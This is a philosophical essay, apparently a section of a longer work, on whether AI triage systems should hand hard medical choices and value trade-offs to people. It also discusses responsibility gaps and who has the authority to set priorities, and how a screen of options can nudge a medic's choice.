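Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, defend Chang's argument that hard choices also differ from cases where no comparison is possible, such as whether the number 54 is tastier than the colour green. It is difficult to say whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, but Michelangelo was clearly more creative than a hopeless composer, so people can compare artists with composers. They can also compare treating A first with treating B first. If treating B first gave only 0.001 more expected survivors and still cut the lowest chance from 0.50 to 0.20, most people would treat A first. They can therefore weigh expected survivors against the lowest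 chance, even if they cannot decide in closer cases.

Chang says that the options in a hard choice are "on a par", and calls this relation parity. Wang calls such options incommensurable, but Chang uses that word only for things that have no common unit of measurement. Options that are incommensurable in Chang's sense can still be easy to choose between. For example, no unit measures both a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement, but the achievement obviously adds more to a life.

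### The small improvement test

Philosophers use a test to distinguish hard choices from ties. Suppose you think neither apple pie nor lemon sorbet tastes better. Someone then adds whipped cream to the pie, which improves it. If the two desserts had been equally good, the improved pie would now be better than the sorbet, so if you still think neither is better, they were not equal.

Now suppose a medic knows all the survival chances for A and B and can't say that either order of treatment is better. The test runs as follows:

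1. Treating A first is neither better nor worse than treating B first.
2. A new dressing raises A's chance of survival when treated first from 0.50 to 0.51, so treating A first is now better than it was.
3. Treating A first is still not better than treating B first.
4. If the original options had been equal, any improvement to one would have made it better than the other.
5. So the original options were not equal, and neither was better.

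A larger improvement, such as one that raised A's chance to 0.55, would settle the matter.

A program with a single score can't reproduce the medic's pattern of judgments. Under the scoring formula used earlier for A and B, the options tie only when the weight on the lowest individual chance is one sixth. With that weight, any improvement in A's chance would put A first. With any other weight, the program ranks one option above the other from the start.

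The test depends on the medic's judgment in the third step, which not everyone would share. Someone who cares only about the number of survivors would treat B first both before and after the improvement, and would not find the choice hard.

### The argument for handing hard choices over

The argument for deferral has five steps:

1. Some triage choices are hard in this sense.
2. A system that maximises a score must either rank the options or call them equal.
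3. So such a system misdescribes these choices.
4. Settling a hard choice takes a commitment that only people can make.
5. So a system should recognise hard choices and hand them over to people.

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, supports the first step by naming the allocation of scarce medical resources in a pandemic as a core example of a hard choice. He explains the second step by noting that developers train a machine learning system with an objective function, which reduces everything good or bad about a result to one number. One number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another, so these numbers cannot represent parity.

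The idea of commitment comes from Chang. She thinks that when reasons don't settle a choice between two options, a person can commit to something that one of them offers. Someone deciding whether to choose philosophy, for example, can commit to its intellectual excitement, which gives her a reason to choose it that she didn't have before. Goodman applies the idea to machines and concludes that only people can make such commitments.

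Goodman sees hard choices as a limit on AI, which he thinks cannot and should not resolve them, but Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, sees them as a reason to build AI differently. She doubts that anyone can stop machines from making choices for people, since banks' algorithms have for years decided who gets a mortgage. She would rather have machines recognise hard choices and ask for help. In a passage that Wang quotes, she writes that in these cases "a machine should halt its processing and await human input."

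### Ignorance as an alternative explanation

The choice between A and B might seem hard only because people don't know enough. An error of five percentage points in A's chance of survival can create the dilemma, and real survival estimates are often off by more than that. If better figures would settle most triage dilemmas, leaving those dilemmas to a medic would achieve little, because she usually doesn't have better figures either.

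Goodman suggests asking whether the choice would still be hard for someone who knew all the relevant facts and everything about which values matter. Many people would still feel torn if they knew the exact chances for A and B, but they might be ignorant about values. There may be a correct weight for the worst-placed person's chance that nobody has worked out. Wang rejects this explanation of hard choices but notes that a minority of philosophers accept it.

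Chang has two replies. The first is that people have authority over some questions, such as which dessert tastes better to them or whether a week of severe pain would hurt them more than a year of moderate headaches, so they can find neither option better without being ignorant of anything. The second is that decisions require practical certainty rather than knowledge. Someone on her way to work may not know that she turned off the kitchen lights, but she can be sure enough not to go back. Someone comparing two options can likewise be sure enough that neither is better and that they are not equal.

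Both replies are weaker in triage. A medic has less authority over whether A or B should go first than over her own taste in desserts. Chang also accepts that practical certainty requires more confidence when more is at stake. A parent who might have left a baby in a closed car needs to be much surer than someone who might have left a light on, and a medic choosing between two lives is closer to the parent.

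The small improvement test can't rule out ignorance about values either. Suppose a medic believes there is a correct weight but doesn't know whether it is 0.1 or 0.2. One extra percentage point for A might still leave her unsure whether to choose A, so she would behave just like a medic who thinks no weight is uniquely correct.

Disagreement between people is even weaker evidence of hard choices, because the physicians who disagreed about many of the 50 clinical dilemmas may each have found the answer obvious. Some participants in the kidney interviews were unsure of their own judgments, which comes closer to supporting the first premise. Some triage choices are plausibly hard, but nobody has measured how many.

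### Systems that leave options unranked

The second premise is true of systems that use a single score, but developers can build other kinds. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) describe a person as having several priorities, each with its own ranking. Suppose someone must say whether a runaway trolley should hit 1,000 strangers or her mother. Saving the most people and protecting her family strongly favour opposite choices, which they call conflict. If the trolley is about to hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, none of her priorities favours either, which they call indifference. Standard models represent both cases as a score difference plus random noise.

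Many developers never learn about this kind of conflict because they make people choose one option or the other. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises this practice and proposes letting people say that they can't compare two options. In simulations by Flanigan and Si, a program needed considerably fewer questions to learn someone's preferences when the person could say they were undecided.

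*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a system that keeps its options unranked must still choose one when it acts. It can apply a hidden weighting, break the tie arbitrarily or ask a person every time, which is impractical on a large scale. This is a problem for a system that dispatches the medic itself, but a system that only presents options can leave them unranked because it never has to act on them.

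This does not defeat Chang's proposal, which requires a machine that can do more than rank options or call them equal. It is a bigger problem for Goodman, who assumes that AI always uses a single score. Even so, a system that can represent a hard choice may be unable to resolve it.

### How a system could recognise a hard choice

Wang calls the difficulty of recognising hard choices the Identification Problem. A Pareto front doesn't solve it, because many options on a front are easy to choose between. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. If cake has any value, neither option dominates the other. Similarly, one order of treatment might save 40 more people but leave a man with a sprained ankle in pain for ten more minutes. If his pain counts, both orders are on the front, and a system that referred every such choice to a medic would refer this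 one too.

A front also doesn't show whether a choice is hard or a tie. One shopper might be indifferent between a bundle of three apples and four oranges and a bundle of one apple and seven oranges. Another might find that neither bundle is better, even after a small improvement to one of them. Both bundles are on the front in either case.

A system's uncertainty isn't a reliable sign of a hard choice either. If it gives A and B equal probabilities, it may be uncertain which is better, or the options may be equally good. Language models can generate text calling a choice hard, and Wang accepts that they could in principle learn to predict which choices people find hard. But the training data would be difficult to collect. A record that someone chose A doesn't show whether she already preferred A, picked arbitrarily or came to prefer A by thinking it over. Few people could reliably label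 which choices are hard and which are ties.

Wang proposes an ensemble, a system containing several scoring formulas with slightly different weights. Each formula represents an acceptable way to balance the aims. If all of them favour the same option, the system prefers it. If they all call the options equal, it treats them as tied. If they disagree, the choice is hard. For A and B, two formulas that give the lowest individual chance weights of 0.1 and 0.2 produce these results:

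| A's chance if treated first | Formula with weight 0.1 | Formula with weight 0.2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | B first (1.170 to 1.150) | A first (1.200 to 1.190) | Hard choice |
| 0.51 | B first (1.170 to 1.161) | A first (1.212 to 1.190) | Hard choice |
| 0.52 | A first (1.172 to 1.170) | A first (1.224 to 1.190) | A first |

The first percentage point doesn't resolve the disagreement, as the small improvement test requires, but the second does.

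Wang proposes this as a concept and hasn't tested it. An ensemble would probably be slower and more expensive than a single formula, and someone would still have to choose the weights. With weights of 0.2 and 0.3, both formulas would put A first from the start, and the medic would never learn that the choice was close. With a much wider range of weights, the system would refer cases to the medic far more often. Developers would therefore still decide which cases count as close, even though they would no longer decide the outcome of every close case.

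Wang argues that AI systems need to recognise hard choices, although START doesn't and people have long accepted ordinary software that doesn't either. Wang's reason is that AI systems often do more general work under less supervision, so the failure matters more. If all medical ethicists were certain that several weights were acceptable and none was uniquely correct, a system with one exact weight would misrepresent their view. People might also distrust a system that never identifies a choice as hard. Wang compares it to a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. People would have thought something was wrong with him if he had found the choice easy.

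### Coins, rules and commitments

A system that recognises a hard choice could flip a coin, though Chang thinks this is never "intrinsically" permissible. She accepts a coin flip between equal options, but the options in a hard choice differ in ways that matter, and she thinks nothing about how they compare would justify leaving the choice to chance. There may still be an outside reason to flip a coin, such as saving time.

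That exception could cover many triage decisions, because deliberating often delays treatment. A lottery may also be worthwhile because it gives both patients a chance. Wang thinks a coin flip is fine for some hard choices, such as whether to holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona, but often unfitting for weightier ones. Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest that a robot might treat both options as good enough, flip a coin and carry on. They say the idea deserves a closer look.

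Chang's own theory also allows people to settle hard choices without a commitment. She calls this drifting, which means choosing an option deliberately but without putting oneself behind it. Someone might drift into law because it is safe or would please her parents, and Chang considers this rational. The fourth premise is therefore too strong. It would be more accurate to say that people lose something valuable when they settle a hard choice without committing. Goodman thinks drifting can be a moral failure when the stakes are high, and cites Hannah Arendt's criticism of people who went along with Nazi crimes without conviction. But a tired medic who taps the first option on a screen is also drifting, so giving her the choice doesn't ensure that she commits.

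Wang reaches a conclusion close to the fourth premise without relying on Chang's theory of reasons. To resolve a hard choice, in Wang's sense, someone with no preference must form one by deliberating and reconsidering her aims. Wang calls machines' inability to do this the Resolution Problem. Some systems can adjust their own goals, but only within a framework that people designed. A machine that could revise its aims as freely as a person might be dangerous, so Wang leaves open whether anyone should build one.

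Another possibility is for people to commit in advance. A hospital could decide always to favour the worst-placed person if doing so costs no more than 0.05 expected survivors, which would put A first. Laitinen and Sahlgren object to programming commitments like this for three reasons:

- The machine would no longer recognise the choice as hard.
- The rule would create new hard choices, for example when the cost is 0.06.
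- The designers may have no authority to make the commitment, just as only the chair of a meeting can run it.

The first objection matters little if the people who adopted the rule knew that the choice was hard. The second means that no rule will settle every case, though a rule could still cover many of the cases a hospital expects. The third is a good reason for a hospital or public body, rather than a software company, to adopt the rule.

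A rule made in advance may even suit triage better than a commitment at the scene. Most of Chang's examples are about people shaping their own lives. Someone who commits to philosophy lives with the result, but a medic who commits to saving the greater number doesn't bear the loss if A dies. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, asks whether a society should give priority to the worst off or to those who would benefit most. Kozlovski thinks an algorithm could easily answer this, but that people who accepted its answer would give up the power to shape who they are. If the commitment belongs to society, people can make it when they write the triage plan, and a system could then apply the plan without asking the medic.

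On Chang's view, a system's prediction can't replace a person's commitment. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports her argument that machine and human values will diverge if people don't make the commitments that machines predict. This is an objection to using a medic's profile, like those in DARPA's In the Moment programme, to settle hard choices. The profile may predict correctly that the medic would favour A, but she hasn't committed to doing so.

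### What would follow for triage

If all the premises are true, a triage system should identify hard choices and leave them to people with the authority to make them. It could still settle easy cases. For example, it could rule out splitting the team between A and B, or put someone bleeding to death ahead of someone with a sprained wrist.

In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang*, a student journalist suggested to Chang that a machine that ignored hard choices would still do well in easy ones. She compared such a machine to well-meaning parents. Someone who followed their advice on everything might never make a bad choice, but would live the life their parents wanted. This is a reason not to let a machine settle people's hard choices for them, but it doesn't justify making a medic confirm an easy choice, such as treating the bleeding patient first.

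The argument also doesn't show that patients would do better if people made the hard choices, because when neither option is better, a system that picks one has not picked the worse one. Chang is concerned about the effect of imposing a false ranking on a large scale. A program that always treated B first would repeatedly disadvantage people in A's position, as though someone had shown that they should come second.

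Asking a person also takes time. Suppose it takes a minute, and each casualty's chance of survival falls by one percentage point while the system waits. If the medic then chooses to treat A first, the chances are 0.49 for A and 0.59 for B. The system could have given them 0.50 and 0.60 by choosing the same order immediately. Waiting causes the same loss if she chooses to treat B first. Her commitment would have to be valuable enough to justify that loss.

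Wang similarly argues that human review of every hard choice can defeat a system's purpose or make it dangerous when choices come quickly and often, as they do in driving and probably in healthcare and war. If one of DARPA's robots waited at the scene for a medic, it could lose the time it gained by arriving first. By contrast, officials deciding how far a donated liver should travel can deliberate before any particular patient needs an answer. The case for deferral is therefore stronger when people are writing the rules than when a team has already reached A and B.

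## The argument from responsibility and who may decide

The argument from hard choices has no force for someone who thinks that every triage case has a best answer. A second argument for deferral works either way. Suppose a system sends the team to B first, B lives and A dies, and every expert later agrees that this was the right order. A's sister can still ask who decided that A should wait, and why. The argument goes:

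1. People harmed by a life-and-death priority have a claim to someone who can answer for it.
2. A machine cannot answer for it.
3. So a person must make the choice.

### What A's sister could ask for

Philosophers usually hold someone responsible for a harm only if she had some control over what happened and could have known what might follow. Researchers at the University of York use the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to show how software can reduce both that control and that knowledge. The software may work from less information than a clinician has, and often nobody can see how it reached its decision.

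A responsibility gap exists when a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible for it. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, traces the idea to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias. When an ordinary machine fails, people look for the designer or operator who made the mistake. Matthias argued that this doesn't work for machines that learn from experience, because they can do things that neither the designer nor the operator chose.

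A European Commission report that Danaher cites distinguishes three gaps that can follow a harm: nobody to blame, nobody to give a public account, and nobody to pay. (Two others concern preventing harm in the first place.) They would affect A's sister differently depending on what went wrong:

| What she might want | If treating B first was right | If the system misread A's pulse |
|---|---|---|
| Someone to blame | Nobody did wrong | Anyone who built, tested or installed the system carelessly |
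| An explanation | The aim behind the order, from whoever adopted it | How the error happened and what will change |
| Compensation | Perhaps nothing | Money from the manufacturer, an insurer or a public fund |

The gap in compensation is the easiest to close, since a fund can pay without finding anyone at fault. Blame matters only if someone acted badly. An explanation matters whether or not anyone did, so the need for one is the best support for the first premise.

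Some philosophers doubt that the gaps exist. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI brings an abundance of responsibility instead. Daniel Tigard, whose view Danaher summarises, argues that if people can trace the harm to a human, there is no gap, and if they can't, nobody is a fitting target and it is a mistake to demand someone to hold responsible. This argument is more persuasive about blame than about explanation, because A's sister can reasonably want to know why A waited even if nobody deserves blame for it.

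The second premise is harder to dispute. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, hold that only humans are moral agents, because AI systems lack autonomy and sentience. A language model could give A's sister a fluent explanation, but it could not regret the death, accept criticism or make amends. Christian List has suggested treating some AI systems like companies and other groups, which can bear a kind of responsibility. But a company answers for a death through people, so this would not give A's sister an answer from the machine alone.

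### Answering for a decision that was right

*Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) makes the strongest case for the first premise, and its argument applies to correct decisions as well as mistakes. Susienka thinks that someone sentenced to life in prison, or a patient told she will not get a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who accepts it as their own and understands what it means for the recipient's life. A doctor who only reads out a system's conclusion hasn't done this, even if the conclusion is right. The patient then does not receive recognition respect, the respect people can claim simply as moral agents.

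Susienka also thinks people who hand over such decisions harm themselves by getting used to leaving their society's hardest questions to something else. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to a particular defendant may start to doubt the law.

These are good reasons for a doctor to explain a ventilator decision in person, but they are weaker at a disaster site. Susienka sets aside emergencies in which people have no time to take control, and focuses on people who already have duties to each other, such as a doctor and her patient. The officer at the railway station has never met Joan and spends less than a minute with her. START doesn't require the officer to consider Joan's life as a whole, so human triage often fails to meet Susienka's standard too. Susienka also objects to judging people by statistics about others who resemble them, but the survival chances in human triage plans come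 from the same kind of statistics.

Susienka concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should debate which ones. On this view, a society could decide that a casualty with minutes to live needs speed more than recognition.

### Danaher's case for leaving the gap open

Danaher accepts that machines can create responsibility gaps and argues that people should sometimes welcome them:

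1. Triage choices are often tragic. Whichever patient the officer picks, she fails another whom she had a duty to help.
2. People cope with tragic choices by denying the tragedy, delegating the choice or taking responsibility for it, and each has a cost.
3. A machine can make the choice without suffering for it, so delegating to a machine avoids a major cost of delegating to a person.
4. That benefit disappears if people then look for a human to carry the burden anyway.
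5. So it is sometimes better to leave the gap open.

The first step draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who compared conflicts between beliefs with conflicts between desires. If you believe that you married on a Friday and then learn that it was a Saturday, you drop the old belief. If you want to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York and choose Aruba, you may still regret missing New York. Williams thought moral conflicts were like conflicts between desires. A physician who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, will still feel that she failed the other.

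One reply is that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so the physician never had a duty to save both. Another is that she does her duty by saving the patient who stands to gain more years of healthy life. Danaher answers that, despite both replies, she will still feel she failed someone. That feeling is weak evidence that she did, since people often feel guilty without having done wrong. But he adds that it may be enough for choices to seem tragic, and his argument can proceed on that basis because the physician carries the burden whether or not they are.

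Of the three ways of coping, denial lets people stay cheerful and keep working, but only if they don't look too closely. Taking responsibility builds character, but someone can always unfairly blame the physician for the patient she didn't save. Delegation can settle disputes that the parties can't, as when two farmers ask an arbitrator to divide a field fairly. But when the delegate is a person, the distress moves to her. Danaher's example is Facebook's content moderators, who look at traumatic posts so that other users don't have to.

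He says people should delegate only tragic choices, and only to systems that take account of the competing values and that they have good reason to think reliable. He also says they should keep making enough moral decisions themselves that they don't lose the ability.

### Objections to Danaher

The simplest of the four objections Danaher considers is that a lottery would relieve people of the burden without a sophisticated machine. He agrees that lotteries suit some cases, such as three sailors on a raft that can hold two, but replies that in other cases people want someone or something to weigh the considerations, such as when a health service has to divide money between hospitals. This reply works for triage when the patients differ a lot.

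The second objection comes from the bioethicist Ezio Di Nucci, who claims that delegating a decision does not reduce the delegator's responsibility. Suppose a hospital's managers let a machine decide how much to spend on treating different illnesses, and something goes wrong. They would have been responsible if they had decided themselves, and Di Nucci sees no reason why choosing a machine should excuse them. In an interview with DataEthics, Di Nucci nevertheless seeks a middle ground that keeps the benefits of delegation, provided that people can reconstruct and explain every step an algorithm takes.

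Danaher has three replies:

- Delegating is a separate act. The farmers can be right to use an arbitrator whatever the arbitrator then decides.
- People who understand that a choice was tragic should be slow to blame anyone for delegating it.
- Nobody should have to bear responsibility for the outcome of a tragic choice in the first place, so it is no loss if delegation removes it.

The comparison with the arbitrator is of limited help because both farmers agreed to use the arbitrator, and the one who gets the worse half can ask for reasons, while A never agreed to the hospital's software. The third reply is stronger, but it doesn't depend on machines. If nobody deserves blame for choosing between A and B, a medic who makes the choice herself doesn't deserve it either. The hospital could protect her by promising not to punish reasonable triage decisions. Danaher doubts that people will change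 their habits so easily, and hopes that machines could be "the disruptive force we need to break this link".

Di Nucci's claim is also an objection to the argument this section began with. If the managers stay responsible after they delegate, A's sister already has someone who can answer for the machine's choice, so the premises don't show that a person must have made that choice. Other philosophers reach a similar view by comparing machines to employees or trained animals, whose supervisors answer for what they do. If Danaher is right, the first premise is false, at least as far as blame is concerned.

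The third objection is that organisations will use machines to avoid responsibility for their decisions. Rubel, Castro and Pham call this agency laundering. In their example, Facebook blamed a complex algorithm after its system let advertisers target antisemitic categories, although the company controlled the algorithm and profited from the advertising. The Stanford representative who blamed the hospital's vaccine algorithm did something similar.

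Danaher replies that if nobody should bear responsibility for a tragic choice, an organisation that sheds it has hidden nothing of value. To stop abuse, he wants organisations to discuss openly whether a choice is really tragic before they delegate it, and he suggests public insurance funds for people who suffer unexpected harm. But somebody usually has to investigate a triage death before anyone can tell whether it was a tragedy or a mistake. A may have died because the team could reach only one patient in time, or because a programmer scored a missing reading as zero. The hospital that bought the software has an interest in calling the death a tragedy, and a fund would pay A's sister without making anyone look for an error.

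Finally, delegation could make the burden heavier, because a programmer has to state how much each idea of fairness counts, while a human judge can strike a vague compromise. Researchers learned this in the debate over COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending, when they proved that some measures of fairness usually can't all hold at once. Danaher answers that developers can build opaque systems, which combine many considerations without showing how they weigh them, and that opacity may sometimes be a virtue because it spares people that knowledge.

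This is his least convincing reply. It conflicts with his own conditions, since it is hard to be confident that a system takes account of the competing values if how it does so is hidden. It would also deny A's sister the explanation she has a claim to, even if nobody deserves blame. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed Danaher's paper for Jotwell, admired it but expected to keep arguing for closing such gaps, though with more nuance.

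### When the medic takes the blame

A hospital could try to satisfy the original argument by having a medic confirm every priority the system sets, so that a person always makes the choice. The danger is that she would answer for a system she doesn't control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest an automated system takes the blame, but this protects the technology's reputation.

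One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to pilots more used to monitoring a plane than flying it. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the warning started again. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. Many news reports focused on the pilots, though Airbus knew of the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

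Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made mistakes, but objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and leaves out the designers and managers who put the operator in that position. Operators aren't blamed after every accident. When the Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. By then investigators had spent months on the cause and found the manufacturer at fault. Elish expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, widely reported accidents, and a triage death after a bombing would be one.

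Liability law can have a similar effect. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) explains why a harmed patient in England would usually sue the clinician. To sue the developer, the patient has to prove a defect in an opaque product, and under a 1987 law, software sold without hardware may not count as a product. A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence, and the hospital can pay the damages.

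In *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023) argue that holding a clinician responsible for a system's mistakes is unjust as well as unlucky for her. On the account they use, someone is responsible for a result only if she acted freely and could reasonably have foreseen it. A clinician may not be free to ignore a system that her hospital has bought, her insurer expects her to use and her patient wants. She may also be unable to foresee its mistakes, because the hospital bought it to find things that she can't. If she overrules it, she may be wrong. Having her employer pay compensation doesn't solve this, because a lawsuit still harms her, and a developer that never pays has little reason to make the system safer.

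Lawton and colleagues suggest that software could show the likely results of each treatment without recommending one. The clinician would then combine the figures with what she knows about the patient, which is ordinary medical work, and could more fairly be held responsible for the decision. Smith and colleagues are less hopeful, arguing that probabilities nobody can check will influence a clinician much as a recommendation does, though perhaps less strongly.

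Suppose the medic chooses B over A because she wants the most survivors, but the screen shows A's chance as five points too low, an error large enough to create the dilemma. She can answer for her aim, but not for the figure, which came from the developer, or for the hospital's decision to trust it. Smith and colleagues want clinicians and developers to share responsibility, and *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) also proposes a shared solution. Sharing risks what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the problem of many hands, in which a dozen people each contribute a little and each can blame the others. A's sister would need one named body to approach first, with the power to get answers from the rest.

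### Who has the authority to set the values

Being able to answer for a choice doesn't give anyone the right to make it. Even if a programmer who set the weight on the worst-placed person's chance at 0.2 explained the decision and accepted all the blame, patients could object that it wasn't legitimate because nobody had asked a programmer to make it. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* points out that people who call for human control of medical AI often leave unclear what the human should do, and whether the human should be a clinician or a patient. It favours making patients partners in interpreting the software's output. That suits a choice between two treatments for one person, but in triage A and B can't each decide who goes first.

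The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed four conditions for setting health priorities fairly when people disagree about values. They began with US health insurers that had to refuse some treatments, and called the approach "accountability for reasonableness":

- Anyone can find out what the decision was and the reasons for it.
- The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting health needs with limited resources.
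- People can challenge decisions, and the organisation revises them when it gets new evidence or better arguments.
- Someone enforces the first three conditions.

A medic at the bedside can't meet these conditions alone. She has no time to publish her reasons, and A may die before anyone hears her appeal. The order of treatment would also depend on who was on duty, since one medic might try to save the most people and another might put the worst-off person first. But the medic knows the patient, which matters for applying a rule and for noticing when it doesn't fit.

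A hospital triage committee does better because it can write down its reasons, apply them to every patient and spare the treating doctor from ranking her own patient against someone else's. But if it consists only of senior doctors, it may overlook reasons that disabled or chronically ill patients would raise at once. It may also leave its reasons unclear, a complaint patients made about the British liver scheme.

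A public body has the best claim to settle disputed values because it can consult the people who may one day need a ventilator. But it is slow, and it needs legal authority to act. Germany's Constitutional Court struck down the federal parliament's triage law because parliament lacked that authority. A public body could reasonably set the main aims and limits, a hospital committee could turn them into a procedure, and the medic could apply it, departing from it for reasons she can give afterwards. Appeals would mostly have to concern the rule rather than individual decisions, since a casualty who needs a surgeon now can't wait for a hearing.

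The four conditions rule out some values but do not settle which to use. "He is from my unit" fails the second condition. "It saves the most people" and "it gives the worst-placed person a better chance" both pass, so the public body would still have to vote or compromise.

Its authority also covers only the rule it adopted, which may differ from the one in the software. In early 2021 Bavaria offered Covid-19 vaccinations to people aged 80 or over and to some younger people at high risk, ranking them by age. *Using automated decision-making (ADM) to allocate COVID-19 vaccinations?* (Lünich and Kieslich, 2021) describes how the software gave each younger person a random age between 80 and 100. Almost all of them therefore ranked above people who were actually 80, and few of those 80-year-olds got appointments until staff contacted them individually. Publishing the rule would not have revealed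 this, so whoever enforces the conditions has to check the results as well.

### Whether the public accepts machine allocation

Lünich and Kieslich also surveyed 1,602 people in Germany about who should allocate vaccines. Respondents were ambivalent about leaving allocation to a machine, and support was higher among those who trusted automated decisions more. The researchers then randomly varied whether a human or a machine had made the decision and whether it gave priority to teachers or prisoners. People considered the decision less legitimate when it favoured the group they would not have put first. Trusting the decision-maker did not significantly weaken this effect, and the researchers found no difference in this respect between humans and machines.

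So a trustworthy machine would not make an unpopular priority acceptable, and a human decision-maker might not either. The survey was about groups waiting for a vaccine, and people might react differently to a machine that refused their mother a ventilator. Most of the Americans Keswani and colleagues interviewed about kidney allocation also wanted people to keep substantial oversight.

Neither result settles who may decide. Prisoners were at high risk of infection, and a dislike of prisoners is a poor reason to vaccinate them later, however many people share it. A public body needs to hear such opinions, but Daniels and Sabin's second condition allows it to set some aside.

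### The version that survives

The original argument tried to get from a claim to an answer to a rule about who makes each choice, and that step fails. A hospital can answer for a priority that its software sets, and a medic who taps "confirm" may be unable to. A more defensible version is:

1. People harmed by a life-and-death priority have a claim to an explanation, and to a remedy if someone made a mistake.
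2. A machine can't meet that claim, and neither can a person who had no real control over the priority.
3. Only people with the authority to set priorities may decide which values a triage system follows.
4. So a system may set priorities only under a rule that such people have adopted, can explain and can change.

Under this version, a machine may send the team to B without asking anyone if a legitimate body has decided that saving the most people comes first and a named organisation will answer A's sister. It may not do so just because a programmer picked a weight of 0.1 and nobody else noticed. If no one with authority has settled the trade-off, the system has no rule it may apply and should hand the choice to a person. The medic who then decides should answer only for how she chose, while the developer and the hospital answer for the figures on her screen.

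## What presenting options without choosing requires

If nobody with authority has decided how to weigh A's claim against B's, the system should leave the choice to the medic, but it still has to show her something. Presenting options without choosing, in the strict sense, takes five steps:

1. Remove the dominated options.
2. State the expected result of each remaining option, with its uncertainty.
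3. Name the value that each option favours.
4. Mark none of them as preferred.
5. Record who chose, when, and what the screen showed.

The first step, ruling out options, depends on someone's values. Splitting the team can be ruled out only if each person's chance of being saved doesn't count as a separate value. The body that adopts the triage plan should therefore settle the list of values before anyone designs a screen.

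Errors in the figures can also affect which options are worth showing. If each chance could be off by five percentage points, no single error would make splitting the team worth showing, but two could. For example, if A's chance is really 0.45 both when the team treats her first and when it splits, splitting gives 1.10 expected survivors against 1.05 for treating A first, and the lowest chance is the same in both cases. A cautious designer would therefore let users see the removed options with one tap.

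### What the medic would see

For A and B, the screen might look like this, with ranges that assume an error of up to five points in every chance:

| | Treat A first | Treat B first |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of survival | 50% (45–55%) | 20% (15–25%) |
| B's chance of survival | 60% (55–65%) | 95% (90–100%) |
| Survivors in 100 such incidents | 110 of 200 people (100–120) | 115 of 200 people (105–125) |
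| What this order favours | A better chance for whoever is worst placed | The most survivors |

Three buttons of the same size and colour would appear below it: "A first", "B first" and "Other options". A warning would read: "This is a close call. If A's chance when treated first is 55%, treating A first is at least as good on both counts." When the medic taps a button, the system would save her name, the time and a copy of the screen.

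Without the ranges, the case for treating B first would look stronger than it is. The ranges overlap for the number of survivors but not for the lowest chance of survival, so the medic can be fairly sure that treating A first helps the person who is worst off, but much less sure that treating B first saves more people.

### How a choice can return unnoticed

Selecting which options to list can settle much of the decision. With nine red casualties and two seats in an ambulance, there are 36 possible pairs, and a team could treat nine people in 362,880 orders, so no screen can show every option. Even the display above leaves out the plan of stabilising A, treating B and then returning to A.

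French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, want military AI to be an "option generator". They think a range of options could help soldiers who wrongly believe they have only two. They also insist that it must never offer just one, because a single option makes it a voice of authority. But sometimes only one option is worth offering. If A's chance is 55%, treating A first dominates treating B first, and listing both as equals could lead the medic to make a mistake.

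A better safeguard is a checklist of the kinds of options a system must consider, such as each order of treatment, splitting up, drawing lots and calling for help. The medic should also be able to add her own. The people who write the checklist can still overlook something.

The system also has to put one option first on the screen. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) describes a system that gives doctors a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and treats the ranking as the system's "preferences" rather than a final decision. A ranked list of casualties would work much like a recommendation, whatever its designers called it. Designers could randomise the order instead. If being listed first gives a casualty any advantage, randomising would spread that advantage among casualties over many incidents, but someone would still have it in each incident. A medic who is used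 to a fixed layout might also tap the wrong button.

Wording can also favour an option even when every figure is right, and it is harder to randomise. According to *SimClinician* (2025), how often clinicians override advice depends partly on whether it is phrased as a firm statement or a probability. Fixed templates that use the same units for every option and show deaths beside survivors would help, but they would give the medic more to read. Some phrases also can't be made neutral, because "worst placed" invites sympathy and "the most survivors" sounds like success.

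A list of options can stop being neutral if one of them is labeled "recommended". *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models health budgets for Thailand and identifies 127 policies that no other policy dominates. It presents them as a way to avoid imposing a single criterion, but then labels one "recommended". That policy costs 18.7 billion baht and prevents the loss of about 847,000 years of healthy life, while the most cost-effective policy costs 17.1 billion and prevents the loss of 872,000. The case for the recommended policy therefore has to rest on fairness, one of the values policymakers were supposed to weigh for themselves.

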